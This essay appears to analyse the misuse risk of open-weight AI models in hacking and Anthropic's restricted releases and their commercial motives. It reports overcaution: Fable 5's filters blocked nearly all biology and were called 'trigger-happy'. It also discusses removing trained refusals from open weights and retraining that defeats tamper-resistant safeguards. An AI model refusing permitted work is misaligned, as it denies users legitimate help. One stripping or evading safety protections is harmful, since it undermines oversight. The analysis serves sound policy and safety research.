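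The usual comparison, with the best open model already available, can also miss harm that builds up over many releases, because each may be only slightly better than the last. Ten releases that each made attackers 5% more productive would together make them 63% more productive, without any single developer failing the test.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. The Firefox experiment is the kind of evidence they asked for, though it measures what the model can do rather than what criminals have done with it.

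### How far behind open models are

Filters and verified access on closed models can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers only until an open model has it too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long open models take to catch up in general ability. He takes an open model's score on an index of AI progress and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

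That gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. This shorter figure matters more to defenders, because it is the time between the ability appearing in a closed product and in a model anyone can download. Defenders with early access to unreleased models may have more time.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) scored models for the research group Epoch AI on a combined index of security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. Its weights had been due at the end of August, so the gap at release was probably about five months. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the scores come from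 only a few tests.

AISI got similar results by comparing release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so neither result shows that the model could attack a well-protected company.

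Open models look better on some tests than on others. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, across 17 benchmarks in all. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

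The most recent result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), was published on 8 December. It found that Kimi performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept behind verified access. Kimi's weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5. On this evidence, Anthropic's restrictions kept that level of hacking ability out of freely downloadable models for nearly five months.

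### What a gate buys while it lasts

Developers can fix many flaws in a few months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got early access to Mythos Preview, and its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws found with the model. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At that pace it could fix about 2,100 bugs in five months, compared with 150 at its old pace.

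Few organisations can work that fast, so it helps to see how the value of a gate depends on the pace of repair. Suppose that a gated model can find 1,000 flaws that attackers couldn't find without it. Each month, defenders fix a share q of the flaws that remain, and users install the fixes. If an equally good open model arrives after T months, the number of flaws left for attackers is

1,000 × (1 − q)^T.

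The table uses Z.ai's two-week delay, Raschka's gap of about three months, and the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, which is six months.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 2 weeks | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 975 | 857 | 735 |
| 20% | 894 | 512 | 262 |
| 40% | 775 | 216 | 47 |

Three extra months help most when defenders fix flaws at a moderate pace. At 20% a month, defenders fix another 250 flaws in that time. At 5% they fix only 122 more, because they work too slowly to make much use of the time, and at 40% they fix 169 more, because they have already fixed most of the flaws.

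The calculation assumes that everyone who can fix a flaw has access to the gated model. If the company admits only the makers of products with 300 of the 1,000 flaws, and they fix 20% of their remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 221 in six months. About 779 of the 1,000 would remain. Admitting more defenders can therefore matter as much as delaying attackers' access for longer.

A filter or identity check achieves nothing if an open model can already do the same job, as Anthropic argued about the jailbreak that Amazon found. It also does little if nobody is fixing the flaws, as with an old router whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Delaying attacks on the router spares some victims for a few months, but every flaw will still be there when an open model can find it. In the Hugging Face case, the restrictions did harm because they stopped a defender from using the better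 tools during an attack.

Fixing software flaws is also more dangerous after filters and identity checks have failed. Every published fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and GLM-5.3 can turn some of those fixes into attacks. Before such models were freely available, a company could take longer to deliver an update without much risk.

Extra time is less useful in biology. Governments could use it to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stockpile medicines, but both take years, so restricting access for a few months mostly just delays it.

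### Whether criminals simply switch

If attackers can download what they need, filters and identity checks on closed models inconvenience honest users but stop almost no attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made roughly this argument in June, soon after GLM-5.2 came out, but it was premature. In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so attackers who switched to it would have had to accept a weaker tool.

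For many criminals a weaker tool is good enough. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) pointed out in September that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but that attacks through previously unknown flaws had not increased. Opportunistic criminals can still break in through flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to search for new ones. Filters on the strongest closed models make little difference to these criminals, whether or not open models are available.

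The clearest report of misuse in 2026 is Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), which describes Chinese state-affiliated groups that have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malicious software. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and the groups may not be running downloaded weights, since DeepSeek also runs its models on its own servers. But the case supports the claim that attackers who can't or won't use American products can use other models.

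The public record probably understates the misuse of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic can find attackers in their logs and publish reports about them. When someone runs a model at home, there are no such logs. Investigators usually see only the finished attack, which may not show whether a model helped, or which one.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thinks the dangers have been exaggerated. In early October Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had changed. Lambert concluded that an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine", bringing more incidents sooner but not a new kind of disaster. Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then surged, in what security workers called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*,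 Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

Lambert is right that some predictions were too dramatic. Many of October's disclosures may be good news, since people can fix a flaw once it is disclosed. But the calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By August, Mozilla and others had spent months fixing the flaws Mythos Preview had found. If the gate gave them time to do that, the calm is evidence that the gate worked. Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so the comparison may be premature.

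### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Since users can remove trained refusals, some researchers try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of terms to find suspicious documents and a classifier to check them. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

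They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. This is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a well-funded group could collect more text and train for longer.

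The models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. Someone who already has the right scientific papers, or connects the model to a search engine that finds them, gets around much of the protection. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. They found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. Results may differ for language models, but filtering evidently doesn't protect every kind of model equally well.

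In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who is retraining the model, and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of such retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Small changes to the test, in some cases just a different random ordering of the data, defeated them. Because the developer can't update the copies after release, a defence that works only against the attacks its designers tried is of little use.

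Neither approach is likely to help much with hacking. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus is a small part of biology, and most users will never need it. But a model that can write and repair software already has most of the knowledge needed to find flaws in it.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what would happen if such safeguards failed. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and gave the biology version a web browser. This partly answers Toh and Jain's objection, since OpenAI tested versions modified to be dangerous as well as the original model.

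Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better in biology than other open models of the time, but OpenAI judged that it would not substantially add to what people could already do with those models. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

The test can't rule out that someone will find a better way to train or use the model years from now. It also relied on a comparison that has since become much harder to pass. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. A developer applying OpenAI's 2025 standard to GLM-5.2 would probably have had to keep the weights closed, at least if it ignored the open models that were already nearly as good.

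### Barring open release at the frontier

Toh and Jain would decide the matter by rule. They propose three tiers of AI systems, which national safety institutes or a standards body would administer:

| Tier | Purpose | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Almost anyone, anonymously if they like | Open |
| Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted |
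| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with identity checks and full records | Not available to download |

Regulators would judge each system's capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field and the evidence of its safety, then assign it the highest tier it reached on any of these. A company couldn't get a powerful hacking model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. A system whose safeguards people can remove would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer showed otherwise. Since users can usually remove an open model's refusals, this rule could also keep many non-frontier models closed.

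The proposal would preserve small open models like the ones for te reo Māori and cassava. But anyone who wanted the best models would have to identify themselves and let someone record what they did, which would put their privacy at risk. Defenders outside a vetted organisation would be shut out, like the independent security researchers whom verified-access programmes already exclude.

Toh and Jain define the top tier as systems "at or near the frontier", but they also leave it unclear how the tier would change over time. If the boundary rises as the best models improve, a model barred this year could become downloadable in a later one, so the rule would only delay its release. If the boundary stays at a fixed level of danger, some models above it may already have been downloaded, and regulators can't recall those copies.

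A single country could not enforce such a rule for everyone. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States alone barred open release, Americans would lose Ergo, but attackers everywhere could still use the stronger Chinese model. The US government has so far chosen not to bar open release. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban again in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

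American companies may still have some influence over the gap between open and closed models. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspect that GLM-5.2 was built partly through distillation, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, making closed models harder to copy could keep open ones further behind.

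Developers of open models could also wait longer before they publish. In the earlier example, where defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, Z.ai's two-week delay would let them fix 106 of the 1,000 flaws. A three-month delay would let them fix 488, if enough of them could use the model in the meantime and no competitor released an equally good one first.

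## Whether firms restrict access for safety or for profit

A developer that holds back a model gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it may also be protecting its business. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same decision. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a useful case because the company gave a specific safety reason, outsiders could test part of that reason, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

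### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

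Members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free credits, or about $2 million each if split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations.

On 1 June Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing. The next day it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to everyone for $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

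In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Yet by 9 June it considered its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Anthropic may simply have accepted less precise filters. It had wanted them to be both strong and precise, but the ones it launched with blocked nearly all biology.

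But the listing may also have mattered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after the filing. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market, so the listing gives more reason to suspect a profit motive for the June release than for the April restriction. The restriction could still have helped Anthropic's reputation with investors, as Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*.

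### What outsiders found about the danger

Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

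Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

These networks were undefended, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected companies once it had access to their networks. At list price, an attempt that used the institute's full budget of 100 million tokens would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500. An organised gang could afford that, so the price alone would not have kept criminals from using the model.

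The results don't show that April was the right moment to start restricting models. AI Directory reports security expert Bruce Schneier's view that the broader risk is real, but that Anthropic's warning could have come months earlier or later. The models' abilities were improving steadily, and Anthropic had to decide when they became too dangerous to sell. Commercial interests could influence that judgement even if everyone was honest about the danger.

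### Commercial reasons to restrict a model

A shortage of computing power may have been the most pressing commercial reason to restrict access in April. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer Mythos Preview widely. Stratechery calls this an opportunity cost, since a chip that serves one customer can't serve another at the same time. Subscribers would have made the shortage especially expensive, because a $200 Claude subscription buys $8,000 worth of tokens, according to an estimate cited in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

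Anthropic was still short of computing power in June. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge subscribers for their usage until it had enough. But a shortage doesn't explain how Anthropic chose Glasswing's members. If it had wanted only to ration the model, it could have sold access to the highest bidders and would have had little reason to give away $100 million of usage. It chose many members by how much damage an attack on their software could do, which fits the safety explanation better.

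A restricted release also makes distillation harder, because fewer people can collect the model's answers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude this way through fraudulent accounts. On safety, Anthropic argues that someone could release a copy without safeguards. It also has a clear commercial interest, because a cheap copy limits what it can charge for the original. Stratechery adds that customers who use open models compete with AI companies for scarce chips. If open models are worse, their users will pay less for chips, and companies such as Anthropic can get more chips on better terms.

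Anthropic's contracts do more than prevent copying. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that forbids customers from using Claude to build competing products, including competing AI models, without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such bans are standard across the industry. The clause applies to any competing product, even a harmless chatbot built by a careful company. It also covers more products as Anthropic enters more markets. Brookings notes that Anthropic already competes with companies such as Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial services, and so with some of its own business customers.

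Restricting access could also limit liability, since a few dozen companies under contract are less likely to cause a disaster than millions of strangers. There is little direct evidence that this influenced Anthropic in April. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this warning reveals little about why Anthropic restricts its models.

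Anthropic has reasons to please the government too. It worked with US officials on the Glasswing expansion, and the June export order showed how much the government could damage its business. But it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which limited its sales to defence contractors. A company that mainly wanted to please the government would probably have given in.

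Finally, a dangerous model can be good advertising. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Glasswing's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide what large companies buy. AIChief adds that selective release helps AI companies set their business products apart at a time when business customers are becoming crucial to their profits.

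Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the idea that the company exaggerates danger to raise its share price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic plays down the danger in the prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company. However, Anthropic may talk differently to different audiences, since the same warning could attract a security chief and worry a shareholder.

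### What restriction costs the company

Anthropic also loses money by restricting its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding Mythos Preview hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off customers in China cost it several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time. These are the company's own accounts, but withholding its best product would plausibly reduce its sales.

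Anthropic may also have lost customers over data retention. Mowshowitz lists Fable's retention rules among the reasons the company's revenue grew only about 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. He also blames unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, so nobody can tell from the total how much the retention rules slowed growth.

Refused requests annoy the customers who remain. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before Fable 5's release, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reports. Customers can take a blocked task to a competitor, as the engineer in Estonia did, and that competitor may have no checks at all. Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might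 release them without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivalled Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests, came out after only five months.

Accepting such costs makes a company more believable, but Anthropic has reduced some of them when important customers complained. In June, Stratechery suspected that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the business data it had started keeping for 30 days. By September, Anthropic had agreed to let businesses keep the records in their own storage. This is evidence against Stratechery's suspicion, but it also shows that large customers can get a safety rule changed.

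### Dean Ball's charge and the best reply

Fable 5's hidden filter attracted more criticism than the commercial benefits. Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that the filter greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His claim stops short of saying that the argument is right. If a company secretly holds back possible competitors in the name of safety, outsiders have reason to doubt its explanations for other restrictions, including well-founded ones.

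A Stratechery article considers Anthropic's leaders sincere, and finds this more worrying than if they were not. It argues that the leaders believe only they take AI's dangers seriously enough, and that the policies they adopt as a result also happen to be good for business. It compares them to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. It still considers the cautious release of Mythos Preview justified.

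If that is correct, asking whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere won't settle much, because people can honestly overestimate a risk when the remedy benefits them or underestimate it when the remedy is expensive.

Anthropic's best reply is that a safety policy can also be profitable, and that independent tests found the ability it had warned about. It can add that it gave up revenue to restrict Mythos Preview, and that its legal form allows this. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After the listing, its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders would struggle to make Anthropic either drop or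 keep a costly restriction.

The risk a company cites for restricting access to its AI models can be real even if the company also profits from the restriction. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mix of motives behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell alcohol without competition from shops. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol, but they give the bootleggers a strong interest in how the law is written. Similarly, a real danger may justify some restrictions on AI models, while companies' commercial interests may make those restrictions broader or longer-lasting than the danger requires.

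### Five tests of a restriction

Outsiders can't read a company's mind, but they can check whether the details of a restriction fit the danger it is supposed to reduce. Five questions help:

1. Does the company apply the limit to itself? If an activity is dangerous whoever does it, the company should stop too.
2. Does the limit track measured risk? A safety limit should be strictest where tests show the most danger, and should loosen when they show less.
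3. Can rivals qualify for access? A competitor with good safeguards should be able to get what a customer with equally good safeguards gets.
4. Does the limit end when equal models are public? After that, it protects few people but may still protect sales.
5. Can outsiders verify the claim? A company that wants to hide a commercial motive benefits if nobody can check the danger.

The table applies these tests to three of Anthropic's restrictions.

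| Test | Hidden filter | Limits on distillation and rival products | Verified access to Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to the company | No | No, AI companies routinely distil their own models | Partly, Anthropic also keeps a stronger model off the market but uses it internally |
| Tracks measured risk | Weakly, Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was | Weakly, the contract also bans harmless rivals | Mostly, with stricter checks for more dangerous work |
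| Open to rivals | No | Only with Anthropic's approval | Yes, Google and Microsoft were launch partners |
| Ends when equal models are public | No stated end | No stated end | Partly, Anthropic has loosened some limits |
| Open to verification | Very little | Partly | Yes for the model's abilities, but not for who gets admitted |

The hidden filter does worst, though its failure on the first test is less serious than it looks. Anthropic could consistently exempt itself because it was worried about developers with worse safeguards than its own. But it should then also have exempted competitors with equally good safeguards, and it gave them no way to qualify. It could have let developers apply and show how they secure and test their models, much as security firms do for Red Team Access. An independent body would have been a better judge, because Anthropic would still have been judging its own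 competitors.

Anthropic's claim to better safeguards is also questionable because METR found its internal monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company has kept the benefits of its own research tools. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and had no plan to release it or to slow development broadly. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

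Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold that model, which Mowshowitz suggests could be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to sell or likely to speed up other developers. Withholding it may cost Anthropic sales, but it also gives the company's researchers a tool that competitors can't buy. A decision not to sell a model is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a decision not to use it.

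The limits on distillation have a better safety case, because someone could strip a copy of its safeguards. How strong that case is depends on which dangerous abilities pass from the original to the copy. A company could measure this by training a small model on a sample of its answers and testing the result. If ordinary programming answers made the small model much better at hacking, there would be a safety reason to protect those answers. A narrower limit would be enough if only answers about exploits had this effect.

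Open models are also catching up, and anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train another model on its answers. Stopping people from copying Fable 5 therefore does less for safety than it did in June, unless Fable 5 has dangerous abilities that Kimi lacks. Anthropic still has a commercial reason to stop them, because copying could help a competitor build another cheap substitute.

Verified access has the strongest case for being a safety measure, partly because competitors have been able to join. They include Google, which develops its own frontier models, and CrowdStrike, whose security products may compete with Anthropic's Claude Security. Anthropic refuses to admit products whose customers can prompt the model, but Claude Security follows a similar rule, so the refusal doesn't clearly protect Anthropic's own product.

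Anthropic has also loosened some cybersecurity limits, for example by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to search for flaws. Kimi's arrival is a harder test of Anthropic's motives, because Anthropic should now either relax the limits on abilities that Kimi shares or explain what extra danger remains. Its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, may be more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use it.

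Outsiders could not fully verify Anthropic's claims even about Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute could test the model's abilities, but AI Directory reports that Anthropic did not fully share the results behind its warning. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, argues that the company also failed to explain, when its own policy required it to, how the model changed its risk assessment. Such an explanation is most useful before or at release, when outsiders might still influence the decision.

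### What competition authorities have examined

US competition officials have taken an interest in AI, but their published work deals mainly with matters other than safety filters. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* describes a Federal Trade Commission staff report from January 2025 on the partnerships that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had formed with Anthropic and OpenAI, including terms such as the cloud companies' rights to exclusivity and a share of revenue. Proskauer quotes the commission as "very carefully monitoring" the inputs that AI depends on. Neither the report nor the quoted remark covers whether a safety filter can be anticompetitive.

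Contract terms are a more likely target. ConductAtlas notes that American antitrust law may apply when a company uses a ban on competitive use to shut competitors out of a market. An investigator could apply much the same tests as those above, especially whether the company would let a safe competitor qualify and whether a narrower limit would prevent the same harm.

Cooperation between AI companies could raise similar questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms. This could help each company find fraudulent accounts it would miss alone. Their cooperation would be much harder to defend if they also agreed on which legitimate customers to refuse.
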